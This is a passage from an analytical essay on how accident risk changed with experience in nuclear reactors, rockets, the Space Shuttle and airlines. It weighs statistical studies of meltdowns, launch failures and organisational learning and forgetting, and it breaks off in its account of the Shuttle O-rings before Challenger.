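Core melts have become rarer. Nine of the ten accidents Cochran counts happened by the end of 1989, in about 5,000 reactor-years, or roughly one every 560 reactor-years. From 1990 to 2011 there was one accident, Fukushima, in roughly 9,500 reactor-years. Counting its three melted cores separately gives one about every 3,200 reactor-years.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque asked how much the estimated risk should have risen after Fukushima, which they treated as a single accident. They applied four statistical models to Cochran's list and the number of reactors running each year.

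| Model | Melts per 10,000 reactor-years, 2010 | The same, 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6.2 | 6.7 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, combined with a risk assessment | 4.1 | 4.4 | up 8% |
| Rate falling steadily over time | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3 times |
| Recent years count for more | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 times |

The first model calculates the meltdown rate by dividing all meltdowns by all reactor-years. The second adds one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years to the real record, to represent a 1990 risk assessment by the NRC. Both assume that reactors were as dangerous in 2010 as in the 1960s. The third lets the rate change by a fixed percentage each year, and the best fit is a fall of about 11% a year.

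In the fourth model, old evidence loses weight as plants and rules change. In the best fit, the weight falls by about 19% a year, so after ten years evidence counts for only 13% of its original value. A single new accident then dominates the estimate. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold increase, but its results imply a 44-fold increase.

That last estimate is hard to believe. With 433 reactors, 19.5 melts per 10,000 reactor-years means 0.84 melts a year, and there have been none since 2011. The model would have lowered its estimate after each year without a melt, but its 2011 estimate must have been far too high. The constant-rate models err in the other direction by ignoring an obvious improvement. The third model is the most plausible of the four, though it assumes that safety improves smoothly, and before Fukushima it implied only one melt every 240 years worldwide.

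### Fewer accidents, but no limit on the damage

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, got more data by using a much broader definition of an accident. They collected 174 events between 1946 and 2014 that killed at least one person or caused at least $50,000 of damage. Some happened at mines, fuel factories and other facilities rather than at reactors. They estimated the total cost of each event, including clean-up, evacuation, lost output and $6 million per death, and concentrated on those that cost more than $20 million.

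These costly events became less frequent after the 1970s, and their rate dropped significantly after Chernobyl. It then levelled off at an estimated 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. The median loss per event also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

The largest losses did not shrink. After 1980, the chance that one of these events cost more than x million dollars was about (x/20)^(−0.55), so a loss ten times as large is only 3.5 times as rare. About one event in 13 costs more than $2 billion, and one in 45 costs more than $20 billion. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 events. Because the exponent is smaller than 1, the formula gives an infinite average loss, so the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones.

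The evidence that losses changed around 1980 is weaker than the evidence that some losses are enormous. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have begun reporting more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median loss without any improvement in safety. Sornette and colleagues used a smaller database of 99 events and found no significant change in the distribution of losses over time, but they found that the rate of incidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl. They concluded that the industry had become better at preventing incidents but no better at stopping them from escalating.

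This matters for a technology whose worst failure would be unrecoverable, because a falling accident rate may mean that people have dealt with the common failures while the worst possible one is as bad as ever.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Confusing instruments and poor training led the operators to misread the situation, and more than half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radiation.

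Control rooms had become too complicated to use well in an emergency. The number of switches, lights and meters had grown from about 3,000 in early plants to about 7,000 in the 1970s, and meters showing related readings could be far apart. Emergency instructions made this worse, because each set applied to a particular accident and operators had to work out which accident they were facing before they could choose a set. The NRC told utilities to write instructions based on a few critical symptoms instead, so that, for example, a crew that saw signs of overheating could start cooling the core before finding the cause.

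Utilities also had to put the most important readings on one panel and move support staff out of the control room, where dozens of them had distracted the operators during the accident. Each plant got a simulator that matched its control room, and the NRC stationed inspectors permanently at every site. Plants improved their backup systems for supplying cooling water, in some cases replacing manual controls with automatic ones.

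Similar relief valves had already failed 11 times, but nobody had told the whole industry. In 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and assess how well each plant was run. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an excellent safety record. INPO keeps its plant ratings private, but insurers use them to set premiums, so badly run plants pay more. Blandford and May consider INPO extraordinarily effective, partly because it deals with workers, managers and senior executives. Operators set up an international counterpart after Chernobyl, but it has little authority and mostly shares information.

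These changes are only partly a case of learning by doing. The 1975 study had already identified small leaks and operator error as major risks, and both were central to the accident. A government study had recommended better control rooms, training and procedures in 1973, and the NRC received another report on the subject in 1977. By early 1979 the NRC had changed little in control rooms because it believed existing plants were safe enough. As with the Comet, people could have found and fixed much of the danger beforehand, but they acted only after an accident.

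Analysis, rather than another American meltdown, prompted many later improvements. After the accident, the NRC asked utilities to look for weaknesses in their own plants, and they used risk assessment to identify more than 500 upgrades that they chose to make. About half were changes to equipment and half to procedures and training. Even before the accident, the 1975 study had found that the small containment buildings of some General Electric reactors would have severe difficulty withstanding a core meltdown. The NRC confirmed this with a larger assessment that began in 1987. By the mid-1990s, about 20 years after the first finding, all 24 American plants of this type had stronger vents to relieve the pressure.

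### The fall in reactor shutdowns

Core melts are too rare to show whether the changes worked, but automatic shutdowns, called scrams, are much more common. Each scram means that something has gone wrong, and it puts heavy stress on the equipment. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* records more than 500 unplanned scrams at American plants in 1985 and about 50 in 2007, when there were 104 reactors. The average plant went from several a year to one every two years. Over the same period, significant events, such as a failure of safety equipment or a shutdown with complications, fell from almost 2.5 per plant to 0.1.

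These figures are consistent with operators learning from experience, but they cannot separate the effect of Three Mile Island from the effects of better equipment, closer inspection or INPO. They also start six years after the accident, and the risk of unplanned outages, most of which begin with a scram, had already fallen substantially in those years.

A scram also stops a reactor from selling electricity, so owners had a commercial reason to prevent scrams as well as a safety reason. Blandford and May found that the industry was more likely to adopt lessons that made plants run more efficiently, such as standard operating procedures, than those that required spending now to prevent an uncertain disaster, such as better flood defences. This could explain why common problems became so much rarer while the largest losses did not shrink. It also makes a tenfold fall in scrams weak evidence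 of a tenfold fall in the risk of a meltdown.

### Can anyone know how safe a reactor is?

Downer argues that nobody can establish a reactor's reliability the way regulators establish an airliner's, because there are too few reactors. He calculates that even if every reactor operating in 2011 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined operating time would be a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the required reliability.

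A few core melts can show that an estimated melt rate is too low, but confirming a low estimate takes far more operating experience. If a machine runs for n years without failing, we can be 95% confident that its yearly failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate of core melts is below one in 20,000 per reactor-year would therefore take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 150 years for 400 reactors.

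Reactors also vary much more than airliners. Some are cooled by ordinary water, others by heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to the local risk of earthquakes and floods. A good record at one plant is therefore limited evidence about another. Downer argues that nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models. He expects reactors to be harder to assess than airliners and also less reliable, because designers have fewer accidents to learn from and each lesson applies to fewer plants.

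He is more convincing about prediction than about learning. The most detailed lessons may not carry over from one reactor to another, but many lessons from Three Mile Island concerned training, instructions and the layout of control rooms, and these applied to plants of very different designs. Regulators can also order changes to a reactor that is already running. By 1976, Humboldt Bay, a small plant in California, had made 64 safety upgrades in 14 years of operation.

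Wheatley and colleagues report a different reply from specialists in risk assessment, who say that critics compare the record with numbers that were never meant to cover every danger. Many assessments include only faults that start inside the plant during normal operation, and leave out earthquakes, floods and other outside events. These specialists consider the method sound and think analysts should apply it more widely. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, add that its purpose is to find weak points in a plant rather than to produce a single probability. They argue that past frequencies aren't reliable probabilities either, because reactors differ and each accident leads to new safety rules.

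This is a good defence of using risk assessment to find faults, and the 500 upgrades support it. But it does not justify governments and insurers using the results to estimate total risk when the assessments leave out floods. Bizet and Lévêque also note that assessments assume operators follow the safety rules.

The calculated risk of a meltdown has mostly fallen since 1975, though not at first. The NRC's 1990 assessment of five American plants gave an average of about one meltdown in 11,000 reactor-years, worse than the original estimate. By 2008 the American industry's research institute put the figure at about one in 50,000. For the European Pressurised Reactor in Finland, Sornette and colleagues give one in 500,000. Nobody can check this last figure from experience, because doing so would take 1.5 million reactor-years without a meltdown.

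Regulators are now considering designs with even less experience behind them. In May 2025 the NRC approved NuScale's 77-megawatt reactor design, which nobody had yet built. In December 2025 it completed its safety review for the construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. Two of the early melts on Cochran's list, in 1959 and 1966, happened in sodium-cooled reactors. TerraPower's design is very different from those, but the return to sodium cooling weakens the case for excluding the two melts from the record on the grounds that the technology was abandoned.

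## How did the risk of rockets and the Space Shuttle change with flights?

Rockets fail so often that a few dozen flights can show whether they are getting safer. Benjamin and colleagues counted 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide from 1957 to 1999, or about one in 11. Jets, by comparison, have had about one fatal accident per four million flights since 2003. Most of the rockets carried satellites rather than people, and a failure usually meant the satellite never reached orbit.

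### The first five launches

Benjamin and colleagues list 19 launch systems that first flew in those years, and five of them failed on their first launch. Fifteen of the 19 had made at least five launches by the end of 1999. The table compares the first five launches with all later ones, for some of these fifteen systems and for all fifteen together.

| Launch system | First flight | Failures in first five launches | Failures in later launches |
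|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | 1957 | 3 | 85 of 1,568 (5%) |
| Atlas | 1958 | 3 | 36 of 292 (12%) |
| Delta | 1960 | 1 | 13 of 266 (5%) |
| Proton | 1965 | 1 | 29 of 259 (11%) |
| Ariane | 1979 | 2 | 6 of 112 (5%) |
| Space Shuttle | 1981 | 0 | 1 of 89 (1%) |
| All fifteen | | 21 of 75 (28%) | 228 of 3,584 (6%) |

The totals overstate the improvement a little, because Soyuz and the related Molniya rocket made over 40% of the later launches. If each system counts equally, the failure rate falls from 27% to about 9%, or by a factor of three.

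General progress in technology does not explain much of this improvement, because new rockets did not start out much safer in later decades. The nine systems that first flew before 1975 failed in 13 of their first 45 launches (29%), and the six that came later failed in 8 of their first 30 (27%).

The builder's experience seems to matter more than the date. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers only American developers that already had at least five successful launches. Since 1980, these developers' new rockets had failed in 15 of 151 first and second flights, or about one in ten. Cross and Vesely also count an old rocket with a new engine or upper stage as new, so their lower failure rate reflects inherited designs as well as experienced builders.

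Cross and Vesely also explain that probabilistic risk assessments are too optimistic about early flights because analysts usually model a mature rocket, leaving out the design mistakes, poor workmanship and wrongly installed parts that early flights expose. They instead used how often each kind of part had failed on first and second flights. For a hypothetical rocket with three main engines, two solid-fuel boosters and two upper-stage engines, they estimated a 13% chance of failure on the first flight. Using some parts already proven on other rockets reduced the estimate to 9%.

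They then estimated that the risk would fall from 1 in 7 to 1 in 75 if the rocket flew ten times without failing. Only part of that drop would come from engineering. A rocket that succeeds ten times in a row was probably one of the more reliable ones to begin with, so the estimate would fall even if the rocket never changed. Ten successes are also fairly weak evidence of reliability, since a rocket that failed one time in eight would still succeed ten times in a row about a quarter of the time.

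### Soyuz, Atlas and Delta

Benjamin and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the failure risk of four programmes. In all four curves the risk halves about every 40 flights, but it starts at 72% for Soyuz and Molniya, 43% for Atlas, 36% for Delta and 13% for the Shuttle. The analysts attribute the shared rate of decline to a shared policy of changing the design or the operation as soon as the cause of a failure became clear.

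Risks that engineers already understood fell much more slowly. On the fitted curves, they halved about every 115 flights for the Shuttle and every 770 for Soyuz and Molniya. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that NASA worked harder on these risks because the Shuttle carried people.

The rockets may have started with different levels of risk because they were developed under different conditions. Soviet engineers developed the Soyuz family under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War, and American engineers developed Atlas under somewhat less pressure. Delta's designers could draw on lessons from Thor.

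The Delta curve is probably too high. It implies about 15 failures in the first 75 launches, but Delta had only 14 in all 271. Delta's true starting risk was probably well below 36%, so building on Thor probably helped more than the curves suggest. The first five launches, with one failure, are too few to estimate how much more.

The shape of the curves is also open to question. Two of the three analysts who produced them later used a power law instead, in a study of the Falcon 9 rocket, *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016). They calculated growth slopes of 0.41 for the Shuttle and 0.50 for two newer rockets, Atlas V and Delta IV. With a slope of 0.5, the risk at flight 40 does not halve until flight 160, while on the exponential curve it halves by flight 80.

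### The Falcon 9 strut

The first 18 flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket succeeded, but the rocket broke up on the nineteenth, in 2015. Investigators concluded that a steel strut holding a helium bottle inside an oxygen tank had snapped at about a fifth of the load it was certified to bear. SpaceX tested thousands of similar struts and found several that broke well below that load. It stopped using these struts and decided to pull-test every new strut before installing it.

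This is an example of learning by doing, since the weak struts had not shown up in 18 earlier flights. But as with the Comet, a fairly simple ground test could have revealed the fault first.

After this accident, Everett and Dezfuli put the chance of failure on the next flight at about 6%, and expected it to fall only to 5% by the fortieth. SpaceX has since flown Falcon 9 hundreds of times with only a few failures, a far lower rate than they forecast. A curve based on the average of earlier programmes can be a poor forecast of a particular rocket's risk.

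### Early estimates of the Shuttle's risk

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew varied enormously, and they did not steadily improve.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| When flights began | managers' belief | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1982 | engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | partial risk assessment | 1 in 131 |
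| 1998 | partial risk assessment | 1 in 234 |
| 2009 | full risk assessment | 1 in 85 |

The managers did not base their figure on a calculation. According to the NASA paper *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the agency had stopped calculating such risks during the Apollo programme because the results were disturbingly high.

The best early estimates of the Shuttle's risk came from the records of similar rockets, including all their early failures. These estimates were much closer to the actual risk than those that judged the Shuttle on its own. A safety officer at the launch range used this method for solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's boosters and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25.

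The 1998 figure was the most optimistic of the formal assessments, although the analysts had 17 years of flights to learn from. They had assessed the Shuttle's main elements but not how one could damage another. Five years later, foam from the external tank broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and the orbiter broke up during re-entry.

Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, blame much of this optimism on leaving out human mistakes. The case studies behind their method cover 54 failures and other serious incidents, 26 of them involving launch vehicles, and show that human causes greatly outnumbered faulty hardware. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had entered a wrong exponent in the flight software and nobody caught it. However, they define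 human causes very broadly. They include insufficient testing, and almost any broken part can be traced to a test that was not done.

### How the Shuttle's risk changed

Hamlin's retrospective puts the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. Hamlin found that over the next 30 years the risk changed in steps, mostly after accidents and other significant events, and that some of these steps increased it. The figures marked "about" in the table start from the 1 in 10 risk before Challenger and apply the percentage changes that NASA analysts reported.

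| Flights | What changed | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1 in 12 |
| up to 25 | ejection seats disabled after the test flights | 1 in 10 |
| 26 and 27 | boosters redesigned after Challenger | about 1 in 17 |
| 28 to 86 | new protection on the boosters' nose caps | about 1 in 35 |
| from 87 | new method of applying foam to the tank | about 1 in 20 |
| from the late 1990s | holes that let trapped gas out of the foam | about 1 in 43 |
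| from 114 | changes after Columbia | about 1 in 65 |
| the last few | | 1 in 90 |

The new nose caps reduced the risk by about as much as the redesign after Challenger, although no fatal accident had prompted them. In December 1988, a Shuttle returned with the most severe tile damage up to then, according to Johnson (2012) in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*. Engineers traced the debris to the old nose caps and changed them. Johnson also lists sealing problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger, but NASA did not redesign the boosters until after the accident.

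The Shuttle's risk rose in the late 1990s after environmental concerns forced NASA to stop using a Freon gas to apply foam to the external tank. The new foam shed more pieces, which raised the risk by about 80%. A learning curve that only falls cannot represent such a rise, and an engineer who assumes that the earlier record of safe flights still applies would miss it.

The exponential curve that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the Shuttle gives a risk of 1 in 8 for the first flight, 1 in 12 for the twenty-fifth and about 1 in 85 near the end. It gets the overall improvement roughly right. But it shows the risk falling by a third before Challenger, whereas Hamlin's figures show a slight rise, so anyone using the curve in 1985 would have credited NASA with improvements it had not made.

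Changes made after an accident can also protect against unrelated dangers. After Columbia, crews began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, and NASA made plans to repair it or send a rescue flight. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, estimated that the risk from debris during launch had fallen by about 70%, half due to inspection, repair and rescue and half to reduced foam loss. The inspections also helped to find damage from tiny meteoroids and orbiting debris, by then the largest remaining risk at 1 in 277. No Shuttle had been lost that way, so NASA knew the size of this danger from analysis.

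### Was the Shuttle really that dangerous?

If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every early flight, the chance of 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster would have been (11/12)^24, or about 12%. An earlier version of the retrospective, reported in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), put the risk at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen, which lowers the chance to 7%. NASA may have been lucky, or the estimates may be too high.

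The rest of the Shuttle's record raises the same doubt. The risks in the table add up to about five expected losses over all 135 flights, but there were only two. If the estimates were right, the chance of two or fewer losses would be about one in ten. This calculation is a little unfair to Hamlin, because another early accident would probably have led NASA to fix some of the later risks sooner.

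The engineers' original guess of 1 in 100 fits the number of losses better. It implies an average of 1.35 losses in 135 flights and a 39% chance of at least two. The record does rule out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, which implies only about a 1 in 700 chance of even one loss in 135 flights.

NASA's check of its risk estimate against the Shuttle's record is inconclusive. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues say that their estimate of 1 in 85 agrees well with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But their estimate is for the Shuttle as it flew in 2009, and both losses happened before the improvements that followed Columbia. If the 2011 retrospective is right, the average risk over the whole programme was around 1 in 25, and the agreement with the record is a coincidence.

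The case for a high early risk therefore depends more on physical evidence, such as damaged seals and tiles, than on the number of accidents. That evidence shows that the early Shuttle was much more dangerous than the late one, but it is less convincing support for a figure as precise as 1 in 12.

### The missed-risk ratio

Benjamin and colleagues studied how much analysts should raise a calculated risk to allow for what they have missed. They divided a new system's total risk by the risk from known and properly understood dangers. A ratio of 1 means that analysts missed nothing important, and a ratio of 5 means that the total risk was five times the known risk.

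To see what Hamlin's Shuttle model would have estimated if neither accident had happened, they replaced its early values for booster failure and launch debris with the much lower modern ones. Before Challenger's last flight, the original total risk was about five times the risk that remained after this change. Before the 87th flight, in 1997, it was still about three times as high.

Nobody had made such an assessment for the older rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred both their total and known risk from the failure record. They put the ratio of total to known risk at about 10 for Soyuz and Molniya, 3 for Atlas and 1 for Delta.

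If NASA will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a new vehicle and expects the total risk to be 5 times the known risk, its analysts must show that the known risks add up to no more than 1 in 500. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a ratio of about 2 for a familiar design built without much time pressure, and up to 10 for a radical one built in a great hurry by managers who care more about the schedule than about safety. They would drop the allowance for unknown risks after 125 flights with a stable failure rate.

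They think the reactor record supports a similar figure, because by their count core melts happened four times as often as the Reactor Safety Study predicted, and ten times as often in the first 4,000 reactor-years. But they compare a worldwide record with a prediction for American plants, so part of the ratio comes from differences in design rather than anything the analysts missed.

The ratio depends heavily on which accidents happened to occur. It leaves out dangers that analysts missed but that never destroyed a Shuttle, which makes it too low. An unlikely accident can make it too high by convincing people afterwards that the risk was high. If the Shuttle's early risk was 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 10, for example, the same known risk would give a ratio of less than 2.

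The Delta figures show how uncertain the method is. A ratio of 1 and a starting level of 36% would mean that Delta's designers knew they would lose more than a third of their early rockets. That would make Delta's known risk about five times that of Soyuz, which is hard to believe. Benjamin and colleagues admit that other ways of estimating the initial failure rate give significantly higher or lower answers.

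Their explanation of the differences is also tentative. They link high ratios to time pressure, new technology and rigid management, which is plausible, but they drew on only four space programmes and knew how each had turned out. There is broader support for the finding that new systems are usually several times riskier than analysts calculate, since Cross and Vesely reach much the same conclusion from a different set of rockets. For a particular new system, we cannot tell from the evidence whether to multiply the calculated risk by 2 or by 10.

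### Starship and Artemis

SpaceX and NASA deal very differently with overlooked risks in their current programmes. SpaceX flies its Starship rocket early and often to find out what breaks, while NASA analyses and tests the rocket and capsule of its Artemis Moon programme at length and flies them rarely.

SpaceX had learned this way before, with its small Falcon 1 rocket. Foust (2026) reports in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* that the rocket's first three launches all failed, each for a different reason, before the fourth reached orbit in 2008. A fourth failure might have bankrupted the company. Starship's first 13 flights were deliberately suborbital and carried no crew, and their results were mixed.

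Starship reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, on 28 September 2026. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026). Controllers announced that they would give up on orbit, then changed their minds, and the ship released 26 satellites on a shortened mission. On 13 November it reached orbit again and released another 26. SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages at the launch tower on that flight, but the booster had to come down in the Gulf of Mexico instead (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026).

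Fifteen flights give less experience with a design if the design changes along the way. In 2024 three Starships in a row made controlled splashdowns. SpaceX then introduced a redesigned upper stage and lost the next three in early 2025, two of them during ascent. These losses are consistent with Cross and Vesely's practice of treating a heavily modified rocket as a new one.

Artemis relies much more on preparation and inherited parts than Starship does. Its rocket, the Space Launch System, uses main engines from the Shuttle and boosters developed from the Shuttle's, much as Delta drew on Thor. On its first flight, in November 2022, it sent an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew. NASA planned to carry astronauts on the second flight, so it could not accept losing a vehicle that early, as Starship's developers could.

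Preparation still missed a problem with Orion's heat shield. On the first Artemis flight, charred material broke away from the shield in more than 100 places. Engineers had tested the material on the ground at higher heating rates than it met on part of the return. In those tests gas could escape through the char, but in flight it built up inside the material and cracked it. This uncrewed flight exposed a fault in the tests, as the Comet accidents did, but without any deaths. NASA planned a different path through the atmosphere for the next capsule.

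NASA's safety advisers warned in their 2014 report that the true risk of early flights could be significantly higher than the calculated risk. A few flights without a failure would do little to rule this out, because a rocket that fails one time in ten still has an 81% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

NASA can also protect a crew without making the rocket more reliable. Orion, unlike the Shuttle, has an escape system that can pull the capsule away from a failing rocket. Everett and Dezfuli take 80% to 90% as a reasonable range for how often such a system would save the crew. With a rocket that has a 9% chance of failing, like Cross and Vesely's hypothetical partly proven one, an escape system that works 85% of the time would reduce the crew's risk during launch to about 1 in 75. This large gain from preparation doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen exactly how the rocket would fail.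 The remaining risk is still more than 13 times the 1 in 1,000 that NASA has asked of commercial rockets carrying its astronauts.

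## Was it experience that made these technologies safer?

Engineers commonly credit lessons from past failures for the low failure rates of aircraft and reactors, a view that *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) repeats. Falling accident rates are consistent with that view, but also with other explanations. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) credits accident investigation, as well as more reliable engines, flight simulators, weather forecasts, navigation aids and air traffic management. Regulators also tightened their rules over the same decades, and airlines retired their most dangerous aircraft.

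All of this happened while flights accumulated, so a graph of accidents against total flights looks much like one of accidents against time. The causes also overlap. The ground proximity warning, for example, was a new technology that engineers developed in response to accidents.

At least among airlines in the same country, wealth is not consistently linked to safety. Oster and colleagues review a 1986 study that found no significant link between an airline's profits and its safety. They also review a 1990 study that found fewer accidents at profitable airlines, but the link was not significant among large airlines.

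### Separating experience from time

An average failure rate can fall without anyone learning anything. Suppose half of all launches use a rocket that fails 10% of the time and half use one that fails 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 5.5%. If the owners retire the worse rocket, the rate drops to 1%, although neither rocket has changed.

Something similar happens with new launch companies. They failed on 57% of their second flights and 33% of their third, according to the online magazine The Space Review, which attributes the drop as much to companies that did not survive a second failure as to companies that learned from one.

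The most useful comparisons hold the date fixed and let experience vary. Two airlines in the same year can fly the same aircraft under the same rules but have different accident histories. Rockets allow a similar comparison because new models keep entering service beside old ones. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) puts the failure rate of orbital launches above 5% and reports no significant improvement in fifty years. Yet individual rocket models became more reliable the more they flew, while new ones mostly did not start out safer in later decades. This suggests that experience with a particular model matters, but much of it does not carry over to the next one.

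The overall launch failure rate may now be falling. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025) reports that eight of 259 orbital launches failed in 2024, or 3%, compared with 6% the year before. If the true rate were still 5%, there would be about a one in ten chance of eight or fewer failures in a year. SpaceX's Falcon 9 made about half of the 2024 launches, so the average increasingly reflects the record of one mature rocket.

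### Do airlines learn from their own accidents?

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) compared 310 American airlines, which together had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. An incident was an event that threatened safety without causing serious harm. The study tested whether an airline's record over the previous three years, with recent events given more weight, predicted its rate of accidents and incidents the next year. It controlled for the airline's size, age and profits, the severity of its accidents, and the total distance the whole industry had flown.

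Airlines that had had more accidents and incidents went on to have slightly lower rates of them. Each additional event in the previous year was associated with a rate lower by 0.04 per 100,000 departures, about 1% of the average rate of 4.07.

The variety of causes mattered much more than the number of events. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 types and measured variety as −Σ p·ln p, where p is the share of causes of each type. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average. The same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer, about two-fifths.

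An airline executive gave an example of how variety among mistakes might help an airline learn. One of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing the aircraft. Within a year, mechanics on another aircraft forgot to put back the engine drive covers, and both engines lost their oil in flight. Either mistake alone could have been blamed on individual carelessness. By comparing them, the airline saw that its pressure for on-time departures had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics.

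A varied record was also associated with fewer later errors by pilots, ground crew and maintenance staff, but not with fewer equipment faults. That makes sense if airlines learn mainly about how people work and manufacturers learn about the machines.

However, the result did not hold for the largest airlines, which made most of the flights and carried most of the passengers. More complex airlines became safer as the whole industry flew more miles. Haunschild and Sullivan say this could reflect other airlines' experience, new technology or stricter regulation, but they cannot separate the three with their data. It therefore remains unclear whether experience made the largest airlines safer.

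### Do launch organisations learn more from failure than success?

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai asked this in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). They analysed more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, while past successes brought no similar gain. Madsen and Desai estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failure but only 34% of what they had learned from success. At those rates, organisations lose half of what they learn from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learn from a success in about eight months.

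A problem with the usual statistical method makes these results much less secure. The method predicts the next result from the numbers of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, applied it to random data in which every trial had the same 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. Past failures still appeared to make later failures significantly less likely, and this happened far more often than chance should allow.

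Rolling a die shows why. Suppose a six counts as a failure and the rolls are grouped by how many sixes came before. Within a group, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises. Every completed group ends with a six, when the number of past successes is highest. A method that uses both counts will therefore make it appear that successes raise the chance of a six and that sixes lower it, although the chance is the same on every roll.

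Bennett and Snyder then tried the method on 41,704 American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. The method seemed to show strong learning from failure, but it produced an effect twice as large on random data. They recommend counting only the failures among a fixed number of recent attempts. When they looked only at the previous operation, in a larger set of transplants, a death raised the next patient's risk of death by about 0.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about 1%. They found no direct evidence of learning.

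They say the launch study and the airline study both used similar methods, but stress that their own results do not refute either. The launch study is more open to the criticism because it used running totals of successes and failures, a method that tends to produce the study's main finding by itself. Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window, which is much like the recommended correction. Their results could still partly reflect luck, since an airline that has just had an unusually bad spell will probably do better afterwards even if it changes nothing.

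The transplant result is also weak evidence about rockets. A surgical team may operate again within days, but a launch failure usually grounds a rocket for months while engineers look for the cause. The best evidence that experience made these technologies safer is therefore still the specific changes that followed failures, such as the pull-testing of Falcon 9's struts. The statistical studies do not reliably measure how much of the overall improvement came from experience.

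### How organisations forget

The safety gains that follow an accident can also fade. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied decades of American coal-mining accidents. According to a summary by his university, BYU, a fatal accident reduced the likelihood of another by about 85%, but the effect had disappeared after five years.

Haunschild and two colleagues offer an explanation in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. A serious error pushes a company to concentrate on safety, which takes attention away from efficiency and innovation. As the accident recedes, attention returns to those other goals. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists the ways this happens, including staff turnover, new leadership, reorganisation and the complacency that follows a long period without accidents.

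Spaceflight programmes have sometimes repeated earlier failures. According to The Space Review, after damaged wiring caused trouble on one rocket, engineers developed procedures and special tools to protect it during launch preparations, but the same problem occurred 12 years later. *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020) analysed eight mishaps and found that failure to learn from earlier incidents was among the nine most frequent problems.

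*The next space flight accident* (Chaikin, 2024) describes how quickly NASA lost the lessons of Challenger, as schedule pressure returned and managers again explained away a recurring fault. If organisations really kept 89% of their knowledge each year, only about 14% of what NASA learned from Challenger would have remained when Columbia was lost 17 years later. The exact figure deserves little weight, for the reasons above. But if organisations do forget lessons, a learning curve plotted against total flights includes experience that the organisation has since lost, and a safe industry gets fewer reminders of why its precautions exist.

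### The O-rings before Challenger

People learned from many accidents about a danger that somebody had already reported. The best-known case involves the joints between the segments of the Shuttle's boosters. Two rubber O-rings at each joint had to keep burning gas from escaping.

In 1977, four years before the Space Shuttle first flew, a test by the booster manufacturer, Thiokol, showed that the joint between booster segments opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called for design changes, but Thiokol thought the joint would still seal, and NASA kept the design. After the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that one of the O-rings sealing the joints had eroded.

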